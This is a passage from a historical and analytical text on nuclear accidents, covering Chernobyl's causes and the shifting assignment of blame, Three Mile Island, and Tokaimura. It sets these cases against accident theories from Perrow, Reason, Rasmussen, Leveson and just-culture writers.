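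The full report became public in January 1988. It still gave the staff's second heating as the main cause, but its detailed criticism of the instruments and the organisation made the error much easier to understand. The authorities had acted on that criticism long before. In the months after the fire, a committee under the industrialist Sir Alexander Fleck reviewed the organisation and found a shortage of experienced staff and unclear responsibilities. Neither pile ever ran again, which suggests that the physicist's judgement was not the main problem.

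### The test at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 an explosion destroyed the fourth reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. It led to the deaths of 31 plant workers and responders and the evacuation of 135,000 people. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type that had a graphite moderator, like the Windscale reactor, but was cooled by water boiling in vertical tubes. The fullest account of the night is in *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), published by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The report is generally known as INSAG-7, after the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the agency's head.

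The operators were testing a safety feature. If the station lost its outside electricity supply, the diesel generators would need some time to start. The reactor's chief designer had proposed powering the pumps until then with electricity from the turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after the steam is cut off. This should have been tested before the reactor entered service, but the fourth unit started up in December 1983 without the test. Earlier tests at the station had given unsatisfactory results. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer, drew up the programme for another attempt during a planned shutdown, and he was in the control room that night.

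The operators began to reduce power in the early hours of 25 April. At 2 p.m., with the reactor at half power, the grid controller in Kiev asked the station to keep supplying electricity. The operators could not resume the shutdown until 11:10 p.m., so the test fell to the night shift.

At 12:28 a.m., while the operators were switching from one automatic control system to another, the power fell from about 500 megawatts of heat to 30, roughly 1% of full power. The programme called for at least 700. They raised the power again but stopped at 200, which Dyatlov considered enough for the test. Even reaching 200 required them to withdraw more control rods to overcome the effect of xenon. This fission product absorbs neutrons and builds up for some hours after a reactor's power drops.

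The rules set limits on the operating reactivity margin, which expresses the absorption still available in the core as an equivalent number of standard rods. Below 26 the operators needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut the reactor down. Seventy seconds before the emergency shutdown the margin was 8, but engineers only worked this out from a magnetic tape after the accident. The operators had no display of the margin. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the controls and took 10 to 15 minutes to go through all its measurements.

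### Steam and graphite

Two properties of the reactor made this state far more dangerous than the operators knew. Both concern its reactivity, which measures how far a reactor is from being exactly critical. Reactivity is zero when the chain reaction is steady and positive when it is growing. Engineers often measure it in units of β, the share of neutrons that emerge late, and a reactor at one β is prompt critical.

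An RBMK uses mainly graphite to slow neutrons, while its water mainly absorbs them. When some of the water boils, steam bubbles, or voids, replace it and absorb far fewer neutrons. The graphite keeps slowing neutrons, so reactivity rises. The void coefficient measures this change, and at Chernobyl it was strongly positive, so more power made more steam, which made more power. Most Western reactors use the water to slow neutrons as well, so the chain reaction weakens when the water boils away.

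At full power, hotter fuel absorbed enough extra neutrons to counteract this loop. At low power, the same increase in heat produced a much larger volume of steam. The steam effect was stronger below about a fifth of full power, and the test took place at about 6%.

The other property came from the design of the control rods. Each had a section that absorbed neutrons and, hanging below it, a 4.5-metre length of graphite called a displacer. When the operators withdrew a rod, the displacer replaced water in its channel that would have absorbed neutrons. The core was 7 metres high, so when the rod was fully out, the displacer sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water at each end. When the rod came down again, the graphite first pushed out the water at the bottom of the core. That raised the reactivity there just when the operators wanted to stop the chain reaction. Engineers call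 this the positive scram effect, a scram being an emergency shutdown.

The flaw in the control rods mattered little while enough rods were partly inserted, because the absorbing sections of those rods took effect as soon as a scram began. Calculations after the accident showed that a scram quickly removed a lot of reactivity when the margin was 30 rods. With a margin of 15, it removed less than one β in the first six seconds, and with 7 it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

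### The last minute

At 1:23:04 the operators shut off the steam to the turbine, which was powering four of the reactor's eight main pumps, and those four began to slow down. Over the next 35 seconds the flow of water through the core fell by 10 to 15%, and a little more steam formed. According to a figure Dyatlov later quoted, this added about 0.024% to the reactivity, or roughly a twentieth of β. The automatic control rods could compensate for that, and the instruments showed no rise in power.

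At 1:23:40 the engineer at the reactor controls pressed the emergency button, and the raised rods started moving down together at 0.4 metres per second. At that speed, a displacer takes about three seconds to travel 1.25 metres. Three seconds after the button was pressed, the alarms for high power and for a rapid rise in power went off. Dyatlov cited calculations that the rods had added about one β of reactivity by then, about twenty times as much as the slowing pumps had added.

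Power shifted into roughly the bottom two metres of the core. Xenon had weakened the link between the top and bottom halves, so they behaved almost like separate reactors, and the absorbers entering at the top did little to reduce power at the bottom. Some of the fuel there overheated and burst, which turned the surrounding water to steam. From then on, the void coefficient drove the rise in reactivity. Replacing all the water in the core with steam would add about 5 β.

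The space around the core was built to withstand the steam from two broken fuel channels. When more than two broke, the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover, tore open the remaining channels and jammed the rods about halfway down. All this happened less than ten seconds after the button was pressed.

Nobody has proved every step of this explanation. The institute that designed the reactor accepted that the rods had distorted the power, but calculated that the surge was too small to damage the fuel. It concluded that something else, such as failing pumps, must have contributed. Other calculations showed severe damage. The results depend heavily on the starting conditions. In one model, a 20% change in how the power was spread through the core changed the number of fuel assemblies that reached the danger point from 5 to 40. INSAG wrote that the cause of the surge was not known for certain,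 but that the rods had probably been decisive.

### The first account and the trial

Soviet scientists presented their explanation to foreign experts in Vienna in August 1986. INSAG relied on it for its first report, the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-1, 1986). According to the report's summary, the operators had withdrawn most of the rods "deliberately and in violation of rules" and had switched off important safety systems. INSAG explained the positive void coefficient and cautioned that a report written so quickly was unlikely to be right in every detail. But it thought the scram had merely been too weak, because the rods had so far to travel. The Soviet delegation had not told INSAG that the scram could add reactivity.

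In July 1987 a Soviet court in the town of Chernobyl tried six men. It sentenced the station's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, its chief engineer, Nikolai Fomin, and Dyatlov to ten years each in a labour camp. Boris Rogozhkin, who had run the station's night shift, received five years. Alexander Kovalenko, the head of the reactor workshop, received three, and Yuri Laushkin, a state safety inspector, received two. The shift foreman and the young engineer at the reactor controls had both died of radiation sickness in May 1986. Investigators put the question of the designers' responsibility into a separate case, which never came to trial.

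The court gave its verdict at the end of July. Soviet experts first acknowledged the positive scram effect at a conference in Vienna that opened on 28 September.

### The charges reconsidered

In February 1990 the Soviet nuclear regulator set up a new commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. The commission compared the design of the fourth unit with the safety regulations in force when the unit was built, and the operators' actions with the rules they had been given. INSAG-7 reprints the commission's report alongside one by a second Soviet group. The table compares the main charges of 1986 with the later findings.

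| Charge in 1986 | Later finding | Effect on the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Running the reactor below 700 megawatts | No rule forbade it | Made the reactor less stable |
| Reactivity margin below the limit | Upheld | Made the scram add reactivity |
| Letting the power fall to 30 megawatts | Cause unknown | Led the operators to withdraw more rods |
| Switching off the emergency cooling | Allowed with the chief engineer's approval | None |
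| Blocking the scram that follows when both turbines stop | Allowed, and required at low power | None that would have helped |
| Disabling the scram for low water in the steam drums | Still working, but left at the wrong setting | None |
| Running all eight pumps at high flow | Eight pumps allowed, but the flow in some was too high | Disputed |

INSAG had taken the supposed 700-megawatt rule from remarks by Soviet experts in the week after the meeting. It now wrote that no such rule had existed, though one should have. INSAG had also stated in 1986 that the blocked turbine signal "would have saved the reactor". But the signal would have triggered the same scram with the same rods about half a minute earlier, and that would probably have destroyed the reactor.

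INSAG and the Shteynberg commission disagreed about whether the operators broke the rules by switching off the emergency cooling. INSAG accepted that the rules permitted it. The commission found one document that gave the chief engineer this power and another that required the system to be ready, and counted the step as a violation. Both thought that it had made no difference. INSAG still objected that the operators had left the emergency cooling off for some eleven hours while the reactor ran at half power, although the test did not require it to be off.

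The commission's account of the fall in power is inconsistent. In one passage it blames the engineer at the controls for failing to correct an imbalance quickly enough, but in another, which is safer to rely on, it says the reason is unknown and the evidence is too contradictory for a verdict.

That left the breach of the reactivity margin as the one upheld charge that clearly mattered. The rules described the margin as a way to keep the power evenly spread through the core, and did not explain that the scram depended on it. An operator who let the margin fall below 15 was breaking a rule, but he had no reason to think that he was stopping the scram from working, let alone causing it to raise the power.

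### What the designers knew

The designers had much better information than the operators. On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel ruptured in the first RBMK, at Leningrad, and radioactive material escaped. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But a commission set up by the ministry in charge of the reactor's design saw a broader problem, and the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, called for an additional, faster shutdown system to cope with the void effect. Nobody installed one before 1986. The operators at Chernobyl never learned what had really happened at Leningrad.

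The size of the void effect was also known. Measurements at Leningrad and at Chernobyl's first two units had shown that it grew to about 5 β as the fuel aged and workers removed the extra absorbers fitted at the start. The original calculations had predicted that it would peak at only 2 β and then fall below zero, so the designers had assumed that a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down. Calculations in 1980 contradicted this, but the safety case stayed the same.

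Engineers discovered the positive scram effect in late 1983 while starting up a new RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania and the fourth unit at Chernobyl. The Kurchatov Institute wrote in a letter dated 23 December 1983 that a scram after a reduction in power might add reactivity, and that closer study would probably reveal "other dangerous situations". It proposed changing the rods and, until then, limiting how many could be fully withdrawn. On 2 February 1984 the design institute told the RBMK stations that it intended to set such a limit, at 150 of the 211 rods. It never did, and the rods were not changed. According to INSAG, this was because most of those concerned believed the dangerous conditions would never arise.

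The Shteynberg commission also found that the design violated at least nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations. One article required the designers to list every departure from the regulations and get approval for it. They had listed none, so nobody had worked out how to compensate for the departures. The designers made some of their choices for economic reasons. The large void coefficient resulted from trying to get more energy out of each load of fuel. They also designed the shutdown system to avoid full stops where possible, because a station that supplied a large share of the local grid could not simply switch off.

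### Hubris in the control room and the design office

A charge of hubris requires that someone with the power to act received a specific warning and disregarded it. The operators had a rule about the margin, but no warning that a scram could cause an explosion. Power-surge alarms had occasionally gone off just after a scram at RBMK stations, but operators had dismissed them as false, and nobody had given them a reason to think otherwise.

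Chernobyl's operators do not seem to have been unusually reckless. A Soviet psychological laboratory compared them with operators at other stations and found them no better or worse. The commission described how an RBMK could have reached nearly the same state without any mistake by the operators. If an automatic system had cut the power sharply after a fault on the grid, the margin could have dropped below 15 rods within about an hour, and a scram then might have had the same result.

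The designers come much closer to meeting the test. The letter of December 1983 named the hazard, described a situation in which it might occur and reached the people who could change the rods. They proposed a limit in response, so they did not quite dismiss the warning, but the limit was badly worked out. The commission reckoned that an operator could have obeyed it with a margin of only three to five rods, well below the 15 that the existing rules required. It also found no sign that the designers had calculated the worst that a positive scram could do. Assuming without calculation that the danger will never arise is overconfidence, and the written warning had given the designers reason to calculate.

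The charge is well supported against the institutions but less so against any one engineer, because the letters do not show who in the design institute dropped the matter or how many other safety problems the institute was dealing with. "The designers" is a loose term, since the Kurchatov Institute gave the warning and the design institute failed to act on it.

### Dyatlov's defence

Dyatlov received a dose of around 600 rem in the accident. He was in prison from December 1986 until October 1990, when the authorities released him because of his health. In November 1991 he published his defence in Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine. He argued that the operators' logic had been sound, that nearly all the alleged violations were fictitious, and that the design was "the sole reason" for the accident.

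In Dyatlov's account, the last moments were calm. The plan was to shut the reactor down at the start of the test. The shift foreman gave the order about half a minute late but showed no alarm, and Dyatlov thought nothing of it. The Shteynberg commission could not establish why the engineer pressed the shutdown button, but the records show no emergency beforehand, which supports that part of Dyatlov's account.

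Dyatlov admitted one mistake, that the staff had overlooked the fall in the margin. In a reply to INSAG that Nuclear Engineering International printed in 1995, he argued that this had mattered little. The rules required a margin of at least 15 rods and the reactor had 8, so the operators had seven rods "on their conscience". By his calculation, those seven had added 0.14 percentage points to a void effect that was already 2.5 to 3%. But he left out the missing rods' effect on the scram. On the figures quoted by the commission, they made the scram speed up the reaction instead of weakly slowing it, and that probably mattered a good deal more than the addition to the void effect.

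Dyatlov and INSAG also disagreed about the decision to run the test at 200 megawatts. INSAG maintained that the operators changed the plan on the spot because they could not reach 700, when they should have stopped to consider the state of the reactor. Dyatlov replied that 200 was enough for the test, and that the 700 figure came from a separate check of the safety valves, which was to have been done first. He added that raising the power further would have been easy, since the power coefficient was positive. That may be physically true, but it cannot have been part of his reasoning at the time, because he had written in 1991 that the operators could not have known the coefficient was positive.

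INSAG blamed both the design and the operators. It withdrew several of its charges against the operators but still considered some of their actions "most ill judged". It pointed out that with nearly all the rods fully out, even well-designed rods would have been slow to take effect. INSAG found it reprehensible both that the fault in the rods had been known for so long without being corrected and that the staff had improvised changes to the test while the reactor was in an unfamiliar state.

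The reactor would probably have shut down safely that night if the rods had been built without the water gap, or if the operators had kept to the required margin. Dyatlov's word "sole" is therefore wrong as a statement about causes. It is easier to defend as a statement about blame, because the operators did not know what the margin was for, while the designers had been told that the rods were dangerous.

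### Safety culture

INSAG introduced the term "safety culture" in its first report on Chernobyl, in 1986, to mean the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk. It explained the term more fully in a 1991 booklet. In the 1986 report, INSAG used it mainly to criticise the operators. By 1992 it was also applying the term to the designers, builders, ministries and regulators, and wrote that the whole accident could be said to have flowed from a deficient safety culture.

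The term "safety culture" is so broad that any organisation that has had an accident can be said to have lacked one, and the term alone does not identify what to change. It is more useful when it refers to habits that an inspector could have observed beforehand. Staff at Chernobyl left a safety system off for eleven hours without needing to, and went ahead with a test after its starting conditions had changed. Engineers at the design institute promised a restriction in writing, and nobody checked whether it had come into force. Until 1984 the regulator belonged to the ministry responsible for the reactor's design. Most stations tied staff bonuses and penalties to meeting the production plan. Most of these were latent conditions, the subject of a theory that James Reason developed in this period.

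According to an explanation the commission quoted from the Kurchatov Institute's side, the designers relied so heavily on rules because years of running military reactors without accidents had persuaded them that correct instructions were enough to guarantee safety. They therefore left operators to watch a quantity that no instrument displayed, although they could have made the reactor shut itself down at a safe limit.

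### Why the verdict moved

Physics was part of the reason. After the Vienna meeting, analysts in several countries tried to reproduce the surge from the Soviet data. Some found that steam alone did not make the power rise fast enough, so they looked for another source of reactivity. Western analysts were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the rods had supplied it. The Kurchatov Institute, meanwhile, had compared the recorded data with 13 possible explanations, including sabotage, a hydrogen explosion and a burst pipe. It concluded, in a report approved after the Vienna meeting, that only the effect of the rods' displacers fitted the data.

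But some Soviet experts had reached that conclusion months before Vienna. On 1 May 1986, five days after the explosion, V. P. Volkov, head of the Kurchatov Institute's RBMK safety group, wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Alexandrov, that the design of the core, not the operators, had caused the accident. He wrote to the country's leaders on 9 May. At the end of May, experts from the power ministry blamed the "fundamentally faulty design" of the rods, together with the void coefficient and the operators' breach of the margin.

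The people who decided what had caused the Chernobyl accident had a stake in the answer. A deputy minister from the ministry responsible for the reactor's design led the first official inquiry, in early May. In June, Alexandrov, whose institute was the reactor's scientific manager, chaired two meetings of a government scientific council. According to the Shteynberg commission, those meetings reduced the causes to staff errors and settled what the Soviet delegation would tell the IAEA. The power ministry also had a stake, since it ran the stations and stood to gain if the reactor was blamed. Its experts nevertheless listed the operators' breach among the causes, while the account given to the IAEA left out the control rods.

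Armen Abagyan's part in this is hard to explain by ignorance, because he was one of the power ministry experts who had blamed the rods in May. In August he was in Vienna with the delegation that did not mention them. He later chaired the second Soviet group whose report INSAG printed in 1992. INSAG acknowledged that its first report would have been different if the Soviet side had disclosed the fault in the rods.

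Meanwhile the engineers were correcting the design. Less than a month and a half after the accident, they announced that every RBMK would get extra absorbers to reduce the void effect, that the minimum margin would double to 30 rods, and that the rods would no longer come all the way out. Later they replaced the rods with ones that left no water beneath them, and added a fast shutdown system that acts within 2.5 seconds. The commission remarked that these changes made little sense if the operators alone had been at fault.

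Shteynberg's commission also had interests in the outcome. He had worked at Chernobyl, and the regulator that appointed him had reason to show that others had ignored its rules. But the commission's case against the design rests on dated letters, published regulations and calculations by several institutes, all of which opponents could check. In March 1990 the director of the design institute, the deputy director of the Kurchatov Institute and Abagyan signed a letter on the causes of the accident. They put the low reactivity margin first but also listed deficiencies in the rod design.

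## Theories of system accidents and fair blame, 1979–2012

The verdict on Chernobyl changed because of new facts about one type of reactor. By then, other researchers were already looking for explanations of accidents that would apply to dangerous technology in general. They had started with the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, seven years before Chernobyl.

### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps that sent water to the steam generators stopped at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island power station. The reactor shut down within seconds. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure in the cooling system, but then stuck open. The valve's indicator light went out, and the operators took this to mean the valve had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the electrical signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.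 No instrument measured how much water covered the core, so the operators relied on the level in the pressuriser, a tank that regulates the pressure. Steam elsewhere in the system was pushing that level up, so they concluded there was too much water, when there was far too little, and throttled the emergency pumps that were replacing it. About half the core melted, though little radioactivity escaped.

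The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny of Dartmouth College, concluded that the operators' actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It traced those actions to poor training, unclear procedures, a confusing control room and a failure to learn from experience. In September 1977, the same kind of valve that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency water. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, with the reactor at only 9% of full power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors urged it to send its customers new instructions, but none reached Three Mile Island before the accident.

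The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island described the fundamental problems as "people-related problems and not equipment problems" in the *Attitudes and Practices* section of its report. Physics Today used half of that phrase in its headline, *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*. The commission had examined the company that ran the plant, its main suppliers and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as well as the operators, though a reader of the headline might think only of the operators. It found that the NRC was too preoccupied with licensing plants to give priority to overall safety. MIT Technology Review's *Sustainable Energy* quotes an account of a manufacturer's head of training who was proud of having banned engineers from teaching operators, on the grounds that engineers could not make themselves understood.

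### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist who wrote a paper for the commission, thought the trouble came from the kind of system a nuclear plant is. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he classified technologies by two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts can affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that each step follows quickly from the last and nobody can pause the process to think. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but has enough slack that problems can usually wait.

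Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small faults will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw, and the damage will spread before anyone understands what is happening. He called this a normal accident because it follows from the nature of the system, even if it happens very rarely.

An accident at a plutonium-recovery plant at Windscale on 24 August 1970 shows what he meant by complexity. McLaughlin and colleagues describe how each batch of solution held about 300 grams of plutonium, roughly half the smallest amount that can become critical. The batches drained from a vessel through a 25-foot-deep bend in the pipe, which engineers had installed to stop contamination flowing back. Some solvent had got into the vessel and, because it was lighter than the solution, the liquid in the bend held it there. It took up a little plutonium from every batch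 that passed. After several months, and perhaps as long as two years, about 39 litres of solvent contained 2.15 kg. An ordinary transfer then mixed the layers in a way that set off a chain reaction lasting less than ten seconds. The bend had helped to cause the accident by trapping the solvent, but investigators had to cut a hole in the roof, look into the vessel with fibre optics and build a transparent model before they understood what had happened. The burst was small, and neither of the two people in the plant received more than about 2 rad.

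Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would help, because each one can interact with everything else. He also saw conflicting demands on operators, who need freedom to improvise when a fault is puzzling but must follow a central plan exactly when the process is tightly coupled. He concluded that society should give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons. An investigator who accepts the theory looks for the combination of faults behind an accident and asks whether anyone could have understood it at the time. If nobody could, blaming the operators makes little sense.

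Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that some organisations run such systems for years with very few accidents. From the mid-1980s they studied air traffic control, a nuclear power station and American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, planes take off and land about a minute apart on a deck crowded with fuel and weapons, and many of the crew are new each year. The researchers saw constant training and overlapping checks. When the pace rose, senior officers deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, and crew members who reported their own mistakes could expect praise. Investigators from this school look for such habits and ask when they lapsed.

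The problem is how researchers chose the examples. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009) defines high-reliability organisations as those that work under very trying conditions and still have very few accidents. An organisation that has several accidents no longer qualifies, so nothing could count against the claim. The Berkeley group also had no accident-prone carriers to compare with the safe ones.

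Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by searching the records of the American nuclear forces, which had never had an accidental nuclear detonation. He found many close calls and thought they supported Perrow's theory. In one case, the Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, so that if the base's signals stopped, the crew could check whether it had been attacked. In January 1968 the bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar, the loss of signals could have been mistaken for an attack, which was the error the flights were meant to prevent.

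Perrow's theory is hard to test. He placed technologies on his chart by judgement and gave no scale for complexity or coupling. The theory fits a plant that melts down, but it also fits one that runs for thirty years without an accident, because normal accidents are rare. Hindsight can also make a system look more complex after an accident than it did before. Frederick Wolf tried to test the theory properly in 2001 by scoring American oil refineries for complexity, and found more accidental releases at the complex ones. This gives the theory some support, although a complex refinery also has more parts that can leak. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued that even Three Mile Island fits the theory badly, since a similar incident had already happened at Davis-Besse. His objection is a good one, because an engineer had described the earlier incident in a memo, which shows that people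 could understand this kind of accident.

### Latent conditions

James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, was more interested in faults that people could have found. In *Human Error* (1990) he distinguished active errors from what he later called latent conditions. In his best-known image, which came later, each layer of protection is a slice of Swiss cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes briefly line up.

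A fuel-reprocessing plant in Idaho had an accident on 17 October 1978 that could have been written to illustrate the model. A washing solution had to contain enough aluminium nitrate to keep uranium from dissolving in it. For about a month a leaking valve let water into the tank where workers prepared the solution, and its strength fell to about a ninth of what it should have been. Uranium built up in a column until it held about 10 kg instead of less than 1 kg, and became critical. Shielding protected the staff. McLaughlin and colleagues list the safeguards that should have caught the leak:

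- The density alarm on the first tank was out of order.
- The alarm for the second tank appeared on the plant's drawings, but nobody had installed it.
- The chart recorder that tracked the level in the first tank had run out of paper on 29 September.
- The rules required a sample before each transfer, but staff were using an old copy of the procedure that left this out.

A 1974 safety analysis had identified the danger of a weak solution but wrongly assumed that a second fault would also have to occur. On the evening of the accident, the operator was struggling to control the column and lowered the pressure, which probably hastened the burst. An investigator who stopped at the operator's action would have missed almost everything worth fixing. Reason's method is to take each barrier in turn and ask why it failed and how long it had been out of order.

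The weakness of explaining accidents by latent conditions is that nearly every workplace has some, such as a broken alarm or an outdated manual. An investigator who looks for them after an accident will find them, and could probably have found as many in a similar plant that had no accident. Reason came to share some of this worry, and wrote in 1997 that the search for remote causes might have gone too far, since conditions common to all organisations cannot explain why one of them had an accident. The Idaho list is stronger than most because each item concerns the same leak, and a working alarm or a proper sample would probably have revealed it.

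### Drift

Rasmussen offered an explanation for the holes in Reason's model in a 1997 paper, *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*. He described work as taking place within three limits: the organisation must stay financially viable, the staff must be able to manage their workload, and the work must be safe. Managers press for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, which pushes the work away from the first two limits and towards the third.

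Work can become more dangerous without anyone deciding to take a risk. A shortcut that causes no trouble becomes the usual method, and the next shortcut is added to it. People notice every day what a job costs and how tiring it is, but they may have no sign of how close they are to an accident. Several layers of protection can make the danger even harder to notice, because someone who bypasses one layer sees no effect while the others hold.

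An investigator following Rasmussen reconstructs how the working method changed and what each change saved. The investigator also examines the company, the regulator and the government, since their decisions set the pressures. The main difficulty is that organisations change their methods all the time, and many changes are improvements. Once an accident has shown where the limit was, it is easy to pick out the changes that led towards it and call them drift. To show that this is more than hindsight, the investigator needs evidence from before the accident that people knew, or could have calculated, that a particular step reduced the margin.

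### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studied accidents in which no component fails. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999. The most probable explanation is that sensors registered the jolt of the legs unfolding, and the software treated this as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. Engineers had expected such false signals, but the software's requirements did not mention them, so the lander could have crashed without any part failing.

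In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson treated safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a regulator, sends instructions to the process below it and receives feedback. It chooses its instructions using a model of the process, and a wrong model can lead it to omit a necessary action, take a dangerous one, act at the wrong time, or stop too soon or too late. At Three Mile Island, the indicator light showed the operators the signal sent to the valve, when they needed to know the valve's actual position. They therefore had a wrong model of the plant, and throttling the pumps was sensible given that model.

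The investigator draws the chain of control from the equipment up to the regulator and asks, at each level, what the controller was supposed to prevent, what it believed and what information it lacked. This method works well for software and for organisations with many contractors. But almost any accident can be described as a loss of control, so that description alone explains little. The method also does not rank the flaws it finds, and it has no natural stopping point, because an analyst can always add another level above the regulator.

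### Just culture

All these theories draw attention away from the person who acted last, but a just culture still needs a way to tell honest error from recklessness. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), Reason proposed a decision tree for judging an unsafe act. Its questions come in a fixed order, starting with the most serious possibility.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
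| Did the person intend both the act and the harm? | Sabotage | Next question |
| Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? | Substance abuse, with mitigation if it was for a medical condition | Next question |
| Did the person knowingly break a safe operating procedure? | Possible reckless violation if the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct; otherwise the system induced it | Next question |
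| Would an equally competent person probably have done the same? | Next question | Possible negligence, unless training, selection or experience was deficient |
| Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | Blameless, but needs training or counselling | Blameless |

The fourth question is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston, an airline pilot and researcher. An investigator can describe the situation to several of the person's colleagues, without revealing the outcome, and ask what they would have done. At Davis-Besse, a different crew faced the same stuck valve and misleading water level as the operators at Three Mile Island, and also cut back the water. This was close to a real trial of the test, and it is strong evidence that the Three Mile Island operators were not unusually careless.

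The test compares people with their colleagues, so it can excuse a bad habit that everyone shares. That is reasonable when deciding whether to punish one person, but it doesn't mean the habit is safe.

By the tree's criteria, some people are still at fault. At the Soviet plant at Mayak on 10 December 1968, a burst from a vessel of plutonium solution gave an operator a dose of about 700 rem, and everyone left the building. The radiation control supervisor forbade the shift supervisor to re-enter the room. McLaughlin and colleagues report that the shift supervisor tricked him into leaving, went in alone and apparently tried to move the vessel or empty it into a drain. This caused a larger burst, and the shift supervisor died about a month later. He knew about the ban and could easily have obeyed it. Unless shock had impaired his judgement, his action would count as a reckless violation, even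 though he may have been trying to make the plant safe.

Sidney Dekker, a pilot and safety researcher, objected in *Just Culture* (2007, second edition 2012) that people draw the line between honest error and recklessness rather than find it in the act. Words like "knowingly" and "workable" leave plenty of room for judgement, and the person judging is often a manager who wrote the procedure or a prosecutor who has never done the job. Dekker therefore thought that an organisation should decide in advance who draws the line, and that people who understand the work should take part.

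The tree still has some use despite his objection, because a written answer to each question at least gives the accused person something to dispute. But different people can reach different verdicts with the same tree, so it helps to know what the person filling it in stood to lose.

### Seven batches at Tokaimura

In September 1999 three workers at a plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing uranium solution for the Joyo experimental reactor. The plant belonged to JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining. The men usually handled uranium enriched to between 3 and 5%, but this order called for 18.8%, and the limit for such material was 2.4 kg at a time. According to McLaughlin and colleagues, they dissolved each batch in a 10-litre steel bucket and poured it by hand through a funnel into a tank meant for another step of the process. They poured four batches on 29 September. The radiation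 alarms sounded at about 10:35 the next morning, when they had almost finished pouring the seventh. The tank held about 16.6 kg of uranium, nearly seven times the limit.

The approved procedure used narrow columns, in which the same amount of solution would have stayed far below critical. The tank was 45 cm wide, and its cooling jacket was full of water, which reflected neutrons back into the solution. The chain reaction continued for about 20 hours, until workers drained the jacket. Hisashi Ouchi, who had held the funnel, died after 82 days, and Masato Shinohara, who had poured, died after 210. Their supervisor, who was at a desk a few metres away, survived.

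The fatal change was pouring the uranium solution into the tank instead of the columns. VOA's *6 Given Suspended Prison Terms for Fatal Japanese Nuclear Accident* (2003) attributed the reaction to mixing uranium in buckets, but the buckets were nearly irrelevant. If the men had used them and then poured the solution into the columns, there would have been no reaction.

JCO had authorised the buckets itself. The IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999) dates that change to November 1996 and states that the company did not have the regulator's permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Review of the Tokai-mura Criticality Accident* (2000) adds that the manufacturing and quality divisions approved the new manual, but the safety division never reviewed it. Company spokesmen told the press that JCO had not submitted the manual because it knew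 the regulator would refuse. Even this manual did not allow pouring the solution into the tank. The workers apparently did so because the drain cock on the columns was only about 10 cm above the floor, which made filling the delivery bottles awkward. The tank was easier to empty and had a stirrer.

Nuke Info Tokyo's *Judgement on JCO Criticality Accident*, from a Japanese citizens' group critical of nuclear power, traces the problem further back. The customer, a state corporation, wanted the solution in uniform lots of 40 litres so that it could test each lot once instead of testing every can. At the specified 370 grams per litre, one lot contained 14.8 kg of uranium, about six times the limit for a batch. JCO met the demand in 1986 by mixing portions from many small cans. In the 1990s it used the storage columns and finally the tank, which was the only one of these vessels with a dangerous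 shape. Nuke Info Tokyo says the licence review had not covered any of these mixing methods, but McLaughlin and colleagues treat the columns as part of the licensed process.

### Five explanations of one accident

An investigator could fill in a report on Tokaimura quite differently with each of the theories.

| Approach | Likely main cause |
|---|---|
| Perrow | None specific to the theory, since the process was slow and simple |
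| High reliability | Restarting a rare process with untrained staff and no check that they were ready |
| Reason | A manual that bypassed the safety division, and a licence review that ruled out a criticality accident |
| Rasmussen | Step-by-step changes in the mixing method to save time and effort |
| Leveson | A mass limit that nothing enforced at the tank, and no feedback to the regulator |

The JCO criticality accident fits Perrow's theory poorly. The pouring took two days, with a night in between, and anyone who understood criticality could have stopped it. The poor fit counts in the theory's favour, because it shows that the theory does not cover every accident. *Human Factor Analysis of JCO Criticality Accident*, a paper in the journal *Cognition, Technology & Work*, classes it as a typical organisational accident, which is closer to Reason's theory.

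Rasmussen's account best explains how the work reached the tank, because the changes can be dated and each had an obvious benefit. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission connects the shortcuts with financial pressure, and JCO had laid off about a third of its workforce in the year before the accident. Those layoffs came too late to explain the 1996 manual, but they may well explain why the men on the job in 1999 had so little experience. Two of the three had never run this process, which had stood idle for about three years, and the third had only a few months' experience.

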